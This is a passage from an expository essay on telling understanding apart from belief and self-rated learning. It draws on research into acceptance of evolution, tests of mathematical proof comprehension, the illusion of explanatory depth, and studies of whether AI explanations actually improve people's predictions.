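| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed through natural processes that God guided throughout | 12.3 |
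| They developed through natural processes that God set up and then left alone | 14.3 |
| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 |

The difference between the two lowest scores could easily be due to chance. The researchers counted people who chose either of the last two accounts as leaning towards evolution. This is a strict standard, since someone who thinks God guided evolution throughout still accepts that species evolved.

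Knowledge still predicted who leaned towards evolution after the researchers controlled for religiosity, politics, age, gender and education, though less strongly among more religious people. For a person of average religiosity, each extra point on the test multiplied the odds of leaning towards evolution by e^0.160, or about 1.17. For a person one standard deviation more religious, the multiplier was e^(0.160 − 0.077), or about 1.09. A ten-point difference therefore multiplies the odds by about five for the first person and a little over two for the second.

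Weisberg's results probably differ from Kahan's more because of how the studies asked about acceptance than because of how they tested knowledge. Weisberg's team also gave people a version of Kahan's general science test, and it predicted acceptance about as well as their own test of evolution did. Kahan asked people whether a statement about humans was true or false. Weisberg's question did not mention humans, and two of its answers combined evolution with God. In another survey the team cites, 52 percent of people rejected evolution when asked about humans, but only 25 percent did when asked about elephants. Among the most religious people who also knew a lot about evolution, 79 percent chose the account in which God set up natural processes and left them alone, an answer that let them reconcile what they knew with their faith.

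This can't explain the results of Sinatra and colleagues, who asked about animals separately and found no link there either. Their sample may have been too small to show one. Students in one class also tend to differ less in knowledge than the general public does, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The 2024 study of acceptance and religiosity surveyed 11,409 biology students at 15 American institutions, most of them before their courses reached evolution. The researchers compared students' scores on a 13-question test of understanding with their acceptance of several separate claims. Students readily accepted that small changes occur within a species, and understanding was linked to acceptance of this claim about as strongly among religious students as among others. The link was weaker among the most religious students for human evolution and the origin of new species, and there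 was no link among them for the claim that all life shares a common ancestor.

The last result is the least secure because the measure of belief in common ancestry had only two questions. But the pattern explains much of the earlier conflict. Understanding correlates with acceptance when people have no strong reason to resist a claim, and the correlation weakens as the claim comes closer to contradicting their religion. When a study measures acceptance of "evolution" in general, the result depends on who is in the sample and which part of the theory they have in mind.

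### Questionnaires that mix knowledge with acceptance

The choice of questionnaire can also affect how acceptance of evolution relates to understanding and religious belief. Fiedler, Moormann and Beniermann (2024), in *Using different acceptance measures*, gave Germans several questionnaires on accepting evolution, along with the same measures of understanding and religious belief. The choice of questionnaire changed how the three were related among school students and self-identified creationists, but seldom did so among trainee biology teachers.

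Some tests of knowledge partly measure agreement. In *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026) surveyed 827 Americans and scored their knowledge of evolution by how strongly they agreed with statements about it. Atheists and agnostics averaged 24.0 out of 30, and Christians and Jews averaged 21.9. The researchers then gave similar statements to biology students at a religious university. Each statement began with "According to science" in two sections of the course (385 students) but not in two others (384 students). Students averaged 24.2 with the added words and 23.2 without them.

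One student who saw the extra words scored 83 percent on knowledge and only 26 percent on acceptance. The researchers did not randomly assign individual students to a version, but the two groups accepted evolution equally, which makes it less likely that they differed much to begin with. The one-point rise is also much smaller than the effect Kahan reported. But if some religious people reject statements they know to be standard biology, a survey like this will underestimate their knowledge and exaggerate the link between knowledge and acceptance.

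The reverse mistake occurs in questionnaires on acceptance, where a lack of knowledge can lower a student's score. Interviewers asked 60 American undergraduates to answer such questionnaires aloud and explain each choice. Twenty-two took the Inventory of Student Evolution Acceptance, which both Hodson's team and the 2024 study used, and nearly all of them struggled with at least one statement because they didn't know enough biology. One student, who said he fully accepted evolution, disagreed only mildly with a statement that humans do not evolve, because he thought people who die without children don't get to evolve. Another fully accepted evolution but answered "undecided" on whether complex organisms came from single cells, because she didn't know much about single cells.

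Not knowing the science could also raise a student's score. One student who believed that God created humans in their present form strongly agreed that human eye and skin colour came from the same processes as variation in other organisms. She was thinking of how children inherit these traits from their parents, and said that this inheritance had nothing to do with evolution.

The other 38 students took versions of a questionnaire that mostly refers to "evolution" without saying which kind. Of those who did not fully accept evolution, 71 percent answered at least one item with a narrower idea in mind, which they did accept. One of them strongly agreed that all the evidence supports evolution, although she denied that all species have a common ancestor. Students who fully accepted evolution sometimes lost points. Half of them, for example, did not think everyone should have to understand it,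 often out of consideration for religious people.

These interviews had only 60 volunteers, so they can't show how much such answers distort the results of large surveys. But they do give a reason to trust Weisberg's finding more than most. Her team tested knowledge by asking what scientists think, and measured acceptance with one question that takes little biology to answer, so the link they found between the two is unlikely to come from the wording alone.

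Understanding evolution could still do little to cause acceptance, even if the two are correlated, since people who already accept evolution may be readier to learn about it. Weisberg and colleagues cite several college courses in which acceptance rose along with understanding, and others, including Lawson and Worsnop's, in which it didn't. General reasoning skill seems to matter less. In a survey of 724 religious people, reported by PsyPost, Jensen and her colleagues found that those who reasoned better about science were no more likely to accept evolution.

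### Whether teachers should aim at belief

Teachers who want students to accept evolution may have more success if they address the fear that it conflicts with their students' religion. *Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which students tended to accept evolution more after lessons that presented it as compatible with religious belief. The students did not appear to become less religious. Greater acceptance after such lessons does not necessarily mean that students understand natural selection any better, because they may have learned only that their religion allows them to accept it.

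Lawson and Worsnop advised teachers not to try to change beliefs, at least not directly. In a passage that Kahan quotes, they recommended having students compare rival explanations, work out what each predicts, and check the predictions against the evidence. Some science educators go further and say that good teaching should discourage belief in scientific ideas while helping students understand them.

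In *Must Evolution Education that Aims at Belief Be Indoctrinating?* (2019), the science educator Mike Smith and the philosopher Harvey Siegel addressed the worry behind this advice. In 2004 they had held that belief may be desirable but should not be an explicit goal. By 2016 they thought teachers should try to bring students to believe, on the basis of the evidence, that evolutionary theory is at least approximately true. They still advised teachers to avoid the word "believe", which students easily misunderstand.

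For the student who understands evolution and rejects it, their 2004 paper proposed the more modest aim that she come to believe the theory is the best current scientific account, given the evidence. This requires more of her than answering Kahan's reworded question, because she has to know the conclusion and also judge how well the reasons support it. Yet she can accept all of this and still think that scripture outweighs the science.

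It seems right for an exam to ask students whether evolution is the best scientific account, provided that they have to explain their judgment. A student who only ticks a box may be deferring to her teacher, but she can't rely on deference alone if she has to say which fossils or genes would count against common ancestry. Marking her on whether she personally believes the theory would only give her a reason to pretend that she does.

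## Tests of whether a reader has understood a mathematical proof

Researchers who test people's knowledge of evolution and climate change have to work hard to keep beliefs from affecting the scores. In mathematics that problem almost disappears. Nearly every student in a university course believes the theorems in the textbook, but many can't follow the proofs. If a whole class is certain that a theorem is true, differences in belief can't explain why some students answer questions about its proof better than others.

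A student who believes a theorem because it is in the textbook is deferring, as Petra does to her economist. Even mathematicians consider who wrote a proof. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, most of them accepted an argument that supposedly came from a colleague, but they were more critical of the same argument if they thought an undergraduate had written it. The difference may come from teaching rather than distrust, since teachers often want students to spell out steps that a colleague could skip.

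AI has led mathematicians to debate the difference between being certain of a result and understanding it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding and that AI companies often announce solutions too hastily for anyone to isolate the new ideas. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed, and that they already accept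 some proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

Whoever is right, it would help to know how to tell whether someone has understood a proof.

### Seven kinds of question about one proof

University exams are not much help in testing whether students understand a proof. *Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2019) describes a study in which nine mathematicians explained how they test their students' understanding of proofs. Five set problems very similar to ones from the course, such as proving that √3 is irrational after the lecturer has proved that √2 is. Two asked for a proof from the course, which students could reproduce from memory, and two didn't test understanding of proofs at all. The other seven admitted that their methods were inadequate.

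In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) drew on earlier research and interviews with mathematicians to propose seven kinds of question for testing whether a reader understands a proof. Three are *local*, meaning that a reader can answer them from one statement or a few neighbouring ones. These cover the meaning of a term or statement, the logical status of a statement (for example, whether it is an assumption or a result), and the justification for a particular step. The other four are *holistic*, because they require a grasp of the whole proof. For these, the reader has to summarise the main idea, identify the parts and how they fit together, transfer the method to another problem, or illustrate the proof with an example.

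Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show all seven. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. In outline, the version that Davies gave to students goes like this:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many primes, p₁, p₂, …, pₖ.
2. Let n = p₁p₂…pₖ + 1.
3. Since n is greater than 1, some prime q divides it.
4. Since the list contains every prime, q is on it, so q also divides the product p₁p₂…pₖ.
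5. So q divides the difference between n and the product, which is 1.
6. No prime divides 1, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The questions might be:

| Kind of question | Question | Good answer | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What does "infinitely many primes" mean? | No finite list contains them all. | Some primes are infinitely large. |
| Logical status | Why does the proof begin with a complete list of primes? | It is an assumption, made in order to show that it leads to a contradiction. | Mathematicians have made such a list, and the proof builds on it. |
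| Justification | Why does q divide 1? | It divides both n and the product, so it divides their difference. | 1 divides every number. |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | If a finite list held every prime, one more than their product would have a prime factor that could not be on the list. | Multiply the primes, add 1, take a prime factor and subtract. |
| Parts | How does step 3 help steps 4 and 5? | It supplies a prime that divides n, and they show that no prime on the list can do so. | It shows that n is prime, and they contradict this. |
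| Transfer | Use the method to show that some prime is greater than 100. | Multiply all the primes up to 100 and add 1. None of them divides the result, so its prime factors are all greater than 100. | 101 is prime. |
| Example | What happens if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13? | n = 30,031 = 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list. | n = 30,031, which is a new prime. |

Some of the wrong answers contain no false statements. The wrong summary lists the steps of Euclid's proof but leaves out the reasons for them. Another wrong answer is that 101 is prime, which does prove that some prime is greater than 100. But a student can know this without having read Euclid, and it would not help her show that there is a prime greater than a given thousand-digit number.

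The wrong answer to the last question is tempting because n is often prime. The first prime alone gives 3, the first two give 7, and the next three lists give 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. A student who tried only these lists would not discover her mistake.

The mathematicians Mejía-Ramos and colleagues interviewed mentioned two further signs of understanding. One is seeing where a proof stops being routine, which in Euclid's proof is probably the choice of n. The other is seeing why the obvious approach fails.

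### The same questions about the city charge

Matching questions for the argument about charging drivers might look like this:

| Kind of question | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What would drivers pay for? | Driving into the centre at peak hours, not owning a car. |
| Logical status | Which premise could traffic data not settle? | Premise 4, because it weighs people's time against other people's money. |
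| Justification | Why does the argument need premise 2 as well as premise 3? | Premise 3 is about what happens if fewer cars come, and premise 2 is the reason to expect fewer. |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | A charge keeps some cars away, and the time this saves, with the money raised, is worth more than the cost to those who pay or stay away. |
| Parts | Which premises could someone accept while opposing the charge on grounds of fairness? | The first three, which support a prediction about traffic but not the claim that faster traffic is worth the cost. |
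| Transfer | Lorries queue at a port every morning. Would a charge help? | Probably, if it applies only in the morning and some deliveries can move to the afternoon. |
| Example | Describe a city where the charge would not speed up traffic. | One where everybody has to arrive by car at nine o'clock, whatever it costs. |

Luis, who thinks the charge is a tax on owning a car, would fail the first question. A plausible wrong answer to the port question is that the port should charge all lorries at all hours, because ports are expensive to run.

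Questions about meaning, summary and parts can be used for persuasive arguments almost unchanged. The other four types need adjusting because the premises of such an argument support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. A step in a proof either follows or doesn't, but a reader of the case for a road charge should also be able to say how strong a reason is and what evidence would weaken it. To identify the logical status of each statement, she has to distinguish observations and predictions from value judgments. A mathematician can check whether a proof's method works on a new problem, but whether a charge would help at the port depends on facts about deliveries, so a good answer should mention them.

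Examples in such arguments also serve as evidence. New York both illustrates and supports the case for a road charge, whereas factoring 30,031 illustrates Euclid's proof without making the theorem any more certain.

A test for arguments of this kind also needs a question about what could outweigh the reasons given. Nobody can reasonably accept every step of a valid proof and reject the theorem, so a test about a proof will not find anyone like Owen. But a reader could accept all four premises about the road charge and still oppose it, because none of them mentions people just outside the zone, who might get more traffic.

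### Building and checking a test

Mejía-Ramos and his team later developed multiple-choice tests for Euclid's proof and two others. The project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, describes three stages. The team first interviewed a few mathematics students using open questions and used their answers to write many multiple-choice items. It then gave the tests to a large sample of students and dropped items that overlapped heavily with others. Finally, it interviewed a few students using both the open questions and the shortened test, to check whether those who chose the right options could also explain the proof.

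The open questions matter because a wrong option is useful only if people who misunderstand the proof would choose it. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, used the same approach to test a related skill, judging whether a proof is valid. He first gave students an open version of his test, then used their answers to write the wrong options.

The finished tests had 12 items each, down from 20. According to Davies, all three passed the usual threshold of 0.7 for *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how far the items on a test agree with one another:

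α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *V*/*T*),

where *k* is the number of items, *V* is the sum of the variances of the separate items, and *T* is the variance of people's total scores. If the items have nothing in common, *T* equals *V* and alpha is 0. If people who get one item right tend to get the others right too, total scores spread out and alpha rises. Suppose that half of the students get each of 12 items right. Each item then has a variance of 0.25, so *V* is 3. If total scores have a standard deviation of 3, *T* is 9 and alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 3/9), or about 0.73.

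A high alpha doesn't show that a test measures understanding, since answers to 12 vocabulary questions might also correlate strongly with one another. A test that works in one place also may not work in another. When Davies gave the Euclid test to 82 American students, alpha was 0.66. For a test on a proof that every third Fibonacci number is even, alpha was 0.75 in one group and 0.58 in another. For a test on a harder proof, that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1, it was 0.53. Scores on the Euclid test did correlate at 0.44 with students' marks in their course on proofs, though both may partly reflect skill at taking exams.

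Students can do well on one kind of question about a proof and badly on another. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) had 33 advanced students from leading American mathematics departments read an ordinary proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The students then answered four questions without looking back at the proof. The share of correct answers was 91 percent for the question about an example, 67 percent for the summary, 54 percent for the justification, and 45 percent for transfer.

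Guessing makes these percentages hard to compare. The summary question offered two summaries and an "I don't know" option. If only 34 percent of students could tell which summary was better and the rest guessed, 67 percent would have answered correctly (34 + 66/2 = 67). For the transfer question, students had to come up with the answer themselves.

Fuller's team also gave some students a *structured* version of a proof, which begins with an overview and fills in the details later. With a proof from calculus, 76 percent of these students chose the better summary, compared with 63 percent of those who read the ordinary version. With the proof about primes, 63 percent of those who read the structured version answered the question about an example correctly, compared with 91 percent of those who read the ordinary one. These were the only two clear differences in nine comparisons, so they may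 not replicate. But they suggest that a change in presentation can improve one part of understanding and harm another.

Davies points out that students who do well on the test for one proof tend to do well on the others. Among 64 students, scores on the Euclid and Fibonacci tests correlated at 0.63. This suggests that comprehension is a single ability, but it doesn't make a question about a definition equivalent to one about the main idea. The same students may be good at both, while a particular text helps them with only one. An experimenter who wants to know what a text taught its readers should report the score for each kind of question as well as the total.

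### Scoring summaries by comparing pairs

Choosing the better of two summaries is easier than writing one, and only writing one tests reconstruction. But summaries are hard to mark, because good ones can differ a great deal. Davies used a method called *comparative judgment*, which relies on the fact that people are better at comparing two things than at measuring one. A judge sees two summaries side by side and picks the better one, without a marking scheme. After many such choices, a statistical model gives each summary a score. In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers summary A to summary B is

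P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are their scores. This is the same kind of curve that Kahan fitted to questions on his science test.

The 82 students who took the Euclid test also summarised the proof in up to 40 words, with the text in front of them. Fourteen judges, all academics or doctoral students in mathematics or mathematics education, made 919 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The resulting scores had a standard deviation of about 2, so a judge should prefer a summary one standard deviation above average to an average one about 88 percent of the time. The judges agreed well, as scores from one half of them correlated at 0.76 with scores from the other half, and a measure of internal consistency similar to alpha was 0.87.

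The judges may not have been agreeing about understanding, though. The summary scores correlated at only 0.23 with scores on the multiple-choice test. Imperfect reliability lowers any correlation, but it can't explain much here. With reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.66, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at about √(0.87 × 0.66), or 0.76. Correcting for this by dividing 0.23 by 0.76 gives about 0.30, which is still low. It was also unclear what the judges were rewarding, since none of the 18 features Davies looked for in the summaries was reliably linked to the scores.

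Euclid's proof may be too famous for this test. In 27 percent of the summaries, the contradiction differed from the one in the text. Davies suggests that some students were remembering another version of the proof, and that judges may have disagreed about how much this mattered.

The results were more encouraging for the proof about the numbers between 0 and 1. Judges favored summaries that mentioned the method of contradiction and the main objects that the proof constructs. They also tended to prefer longer summaries, even though the instructions set a limit of 40 words, which nearly half the students exceeded. Among the half of students who did best on the multiple-choice test, the link between length and the judges' preferences was weaker and could have been due to chance. Perhaps length mattered in the full group because students who understood less had less to write.

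In *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, Davies and Jones (2021) interviewed mathematicians about how they chose between summaries of this proof. The mathematicians often applied the conventions of proof-writing, so a student who understood the proof but explained it informally might be ranked below one who borrowed its formal phrases. With summaries of a political argument, judges may also prefer those that sound sympathetic to their own side. An experimenter could recruit judges from both sides and check whether they rank the summaries alike.

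### Cost, coaching and answers that need no reading

Carefully validating a test takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated for each new proof. Lecturers can save effort by writing questions directly from the model. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) describes a set of questions for a third-year course and reports that students averaged about 75 percent on them. Without interviews, though, it is hard to know whether students who chose wrong options had misunderstood the proof or the question.

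Comparing pairs of summaries works for any text without writing a new test, but it takes experts' time. At the typical 22 seconds each, the 919 comparisons took nearly six hours, or about four minutes per summary. At that rate, a persuasion experiment with 5,000 participants would need about 350 hours.

Teachers may also worry that students will learn to pass such tests without understanding proofs any better. In *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, Mejía-Ramos considers this partly a benefit, because studying the tests directs students' attention to important aspects of proofs. That seems right if students learn to ask which steps depend on which. It is less true if they learn stock answers such as "it assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction", which is an acceptable summary of many proofs.

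A more serious problem for experiments is that people can answer some questions without having understood the text, or even without having read it. In the transfer question that Fuller's team used, students had to adapt the proof to primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. The original proof uses the number

M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3,

where p₂ to pₙ are all the primes of the required kind except the smallest, 3. Replacing the 4 with 6 and the 3 with 5 gives a correct answer, and a student can do that by matching symbols. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues suggest also asking why a choice of M works, or offering a bad one and asking what goes wrong. For example, a student might have to explain why the product must leave out 5, the smallest prime of the new kind. If it doesn't, 5 divides M, and the contradiction never arises.

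This problem is even worse for the case for a road charge, because anyone who has sat in traffic can guess why it would move faster with fewer cars. An experimenter can measure the effect of such guessing by giving the same questions to similar people who have not read the argument. If 60 percent of them answer a question correctly, compared with 70 percent of readers, reading the argument has added only 10 percentage points.

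## How well people think they understand compared with how well they do

Testing comprehension properly takes interviews, carefully written questions and hours of marking. Asking people how well they understood something or how much they learned takes much less work, and many experiments, including some large ones on political conversations with AI, collect only these self-ratings. The ratings can replace a test only if people who understand more also rate themselves higher.

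### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overestimate how deeply they can explain how something works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing how it worked, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

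People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the error. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. A New York driver might feel she understands the city's toll because she knows when it applies and how to pay it, even if she has never asked why charging some drivers would speed up the rest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

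The fall in ratings shows that people became less confident, but not that the second rating was accurate. An experimenter could check that only by marking the explanations. Ratings can also fall without people discovering a gap in their knowledge of the particular thing they rated. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so someone who has just failed to explain a zip may also become less confident that they understand speedometers.

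### Explaining how a policy works

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the same idea to politics. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a system of tradable permits for carbon emissions, and had each person explain in detail how two of the policies worked. After the explanations, people's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

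People's views also became more moderate. They rated each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the researchers measured how extreme a view was by its distance from the middle of the scale:

extremity = |rating − 4|.

Among the 87 people who gave their views both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to soften their views after writing a poor explanation, so another 111 people gave their views only afterwards, and their average extremity was 1.19.

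The usual measure of belief change could miss this effect. If one person moves from 7 to 6 and another from 1 to 2, their average rating stays at 4, although both have become less extreme.

In a second experiment, with 112 people, some explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained the mechanism became more moderate. Petra, who supports the road charge on an economist's word, could easily list reasons, such as dreadful traffic and experts' support for a charge, but she would struggle to explain how a charge speeds up traffic. In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained the mechanism were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

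The moderating effect, which had seemed to offer an easy remedy for political polarisation, did not replicate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and the third with 343. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want. Rated understanding fell again after people explained a policy, but their positions did not become less extreme. The replications were much larger than the original experiments, in which only 47 people explained mechanisms in the second and 45 in the third.

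A later attempt, Walker, Zhang and Cheng's *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2024), also failed to reproduce the original result. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, quotes it as concluding the opposite: positions were more extreme when people put their understanding of a policy into words.

Explaining a policy seems to make people less sure that they understand it, but it probably doesn't make them more moderate. One explanation is that some people defer to experts. If Petra supports the charge because she trusts an economist, finding out that she can't explain it gives her no reason to trust the economist less. Someone who opposes the charge because they think it is unfair to cleaners might also feel just as strongly after failing to explain how traffic jams form.

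Crawford and Ruscio replicated the older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. When an experiment tests understanding before it measures agreement, asking people how a policy is supposed to work is therefore probably safer than asking why they favour it, because the second question may strengthen the view they already hold.

### An essay, a chatbot and a game with the same facts

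*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' ratings of their own learning with their results on a test. The 43 participants, mostly young adults recruited through a university, learned about either recycling or public transport. For each topic, the researchers chose five arguments, each supported by a fact. One fact was that commutes could be up to 40 percent shorter if 10 percent of people switched from cars to public transport.

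Some participants read an essay containing the five arguments, and others discussed them with a chatbot. The rest played a text game in which the same material came up in a story. In one version, the player has to win over a city hall before a vote on transport. The software did not let people finish the chat or the game until all five facts had appeared. Everyone then rated the experience and, a day later, took a multiple-choice quiz on the facts.

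| | Essay (14 people) | Chatbot (14 people) | Game (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated learning (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Quiz score a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

People who played the game rated their learning lower than people who read the essay, but they scored higher on the quiz. Chatbot users had both the highest ratings and the highest scores, so ranking the formats by self-rating would correctly put the chatbot first but wrongly put the essay ahead of the game.

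None of the differences in quiz scores was statistically significant. The essay readers answered 29 of their 70 questions correctly and the game players 39 of their 75. Seven or eight more correct answers from the essay readers would have closed the gap, and two or three people with good memories could have supplied them. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible for a five-question quiz, an experiment would need about 90 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a question.

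The evidence about ratings is stronger. Chatbot users rated their learning clearly higher than game players did, and they were more likely than either other group to say the topic had become more important to them. This is some reason to think that people's sense of having learned depends on the format, even when the facts are the same. We can't tell from the study whether a game teaches more than an essay.

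Even if the game did teach more, the story might not be the reason. Players spent an average of 13 minutes on it and chatbot users nearly 10, while essay readers could leave after three minutes or less. Some people may have remembered more because they spent longer with the material.

The importance ratings also have a weakness, because participants reported their own belief change from memory. They said after the chat whether the topic had become less important to them, more important, or neither. Someone who enjoyed the chat could easily overestimate how much it had affected her. The researchers had asked about importance beforehand, so they could have calculated the change themselves by asking the same question again afterwards.

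The quiz also tested only recall, and people can remember an argument without understanding it or being persuaded by it. Alavi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which practice tests helped people learn from persuasive texts but did not make their attitudes change more.

### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

A larger classroom experiment gives better evidence that people can misjudge what they have learned. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) studied Harvard physics students who spent the first 11 weeks of a course with an experienced instructor using ordinary methods. In week 12, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to *active learning*, in which students work on problems during class, and half to highly polished lectures on the same material. The two halves swapped methods for a later class.

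Students did better on tests after the active classes but felt they had learned less. In the Harvard Gazette (2019), Deslauriers described actual learning and the feeling of learning as "strongly anticorrelated", meaning that one tended to be high when the other was low. If the researchers had relied on the students' ratings, they would have recommended the less effective method.

ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* lists the researchers' three explanations. Students may mistake the ease of following a good lecture for learning. Beginners are also poor judges of what they know, and they may take the effort of solving problems as a sign that they aren't learning. The text game results fit this account fairly well, since players found the game harder to follow than readers found the essay. People reading fluent persuasive writing may also mistake ease for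 learning.

The amount by which people underrate active learning varies, so researchers cannot apply a fixed correction. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. In a randomised trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, by contrast, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had degrees and had completed a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

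Familiarity with active learning may help too. Deslauriers told the Gazette that overall course evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning. A student whose effort has led to a good result on one exam has less reason to mistake that effort for failure before the next.

### Explanations of AI decisions that feel clear

Researchers who study how to explain AI decisions often ask people whether they understand how a system works. A more demanding test is *forward simulation*, in which people predict what the system will do in new cases. Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters.

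Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, relied on participants' own ratings. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain AI decisions. One was a photograph of a circuit board, coloured to show which areas had led a system to flag a possible defect. Participants saw each chart both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model from OpenAI. With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the system's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

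In a mediation analysis, the method used earlier to study support for city tolls, the increase in rated understanding accounted for almost all of the extra trust. The text raised rated understanding by 0.35 points, and each additional point of rated understanding went with 0.68 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.24, out of a total rise in trust of about 0.26.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the charts any better, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding explanation could have created an illusion of understanding. Of the seven charts, the one about the circuit board had the largest gain in rated understanding. Its text also mentioned that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, which is a good reason to trust the pictures but does not explain how the system finds defects.

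Participants also spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with the extra text, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may have saved them time puzzling over the charts, or some people may have barely read the extra text.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation as well as ratings. They showed 200 people jagged line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. In one class, a short stretch of the line contained an added peak, and in the other, an added dip. The rest of the line had peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed a coloured highlight to find the stretch that mattered.

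The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. In one group the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, and in the other three it overlapped with only 85, 70 or 55 percent of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

With fully accurate highlights, people correctly predicted 69 percent of the AI's answers, and 59 percent of the group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate highlights, people predicted only 52.5 percent correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin, yet 37 percent still said they understood. In the group with 70 percent overlap, people predicted 54 percent correctly, and 40 percent said they understood. Nobody in either of these last two groups predicted more than three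 quarters of the AI's answers correctly.

Ratings were also a poor guide to how well individuals did. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including how complete and helpful they were and whether participants understood the AI. When the highlights were fully accurate, the correlations between these ratings and correct predictions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

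The five ratings correlated much more strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83). People seem to have formed one general impression of the explanations and used it to answer every question. If the same happened in the study by Truss and colleagues, rated understanding and trust would have risen together, and the mediation analysis would have given the same result, even if participants had learned nothing.

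### What forward simulation can miss

Forward simulation is a better test than a rating, but people can pass it without being able to say what they learned. In the group shown fully accurate highlights, 23 people predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's answers. Asked what pattern the AI was using, 12 of them described it correctly, nine described a different pattern and two described none. The other 11 may have learned to associate a shape with an answer without putting the rule into words, much as a mathematics student can adapt a proof by matching symbols. People who could state the rule could usually use it too. Of the 14 people in the group who described it correctly, 12 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers.

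It can also be hard to tell whether people have learned a general principle or the behaviour of one system. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tested whether people who had learned how an AI judged the risk of one disease could apply that knowledge to an AI that judged the risk of another. For instance, being overweight might raise the risk of both heart disease and diabetes, while chest pain might matter more for heart disease. People did best when the explanation showed how the two systems were related, although this explanation took more mental effort to follow.

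The counterpart of forward simulation for arguments is a test of transfer. A researcher could ask, for example, whether the congestion argument for a road charge gives any reason to exempt electric cars. Nadia and Owen should both answer no, although they disagree about the charge. Petra might say yes because she likes the idea of cleaner cars. She should also have to explain her answer, since a guess has an even chance of being right.

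### Asking for a rating that can be wrong

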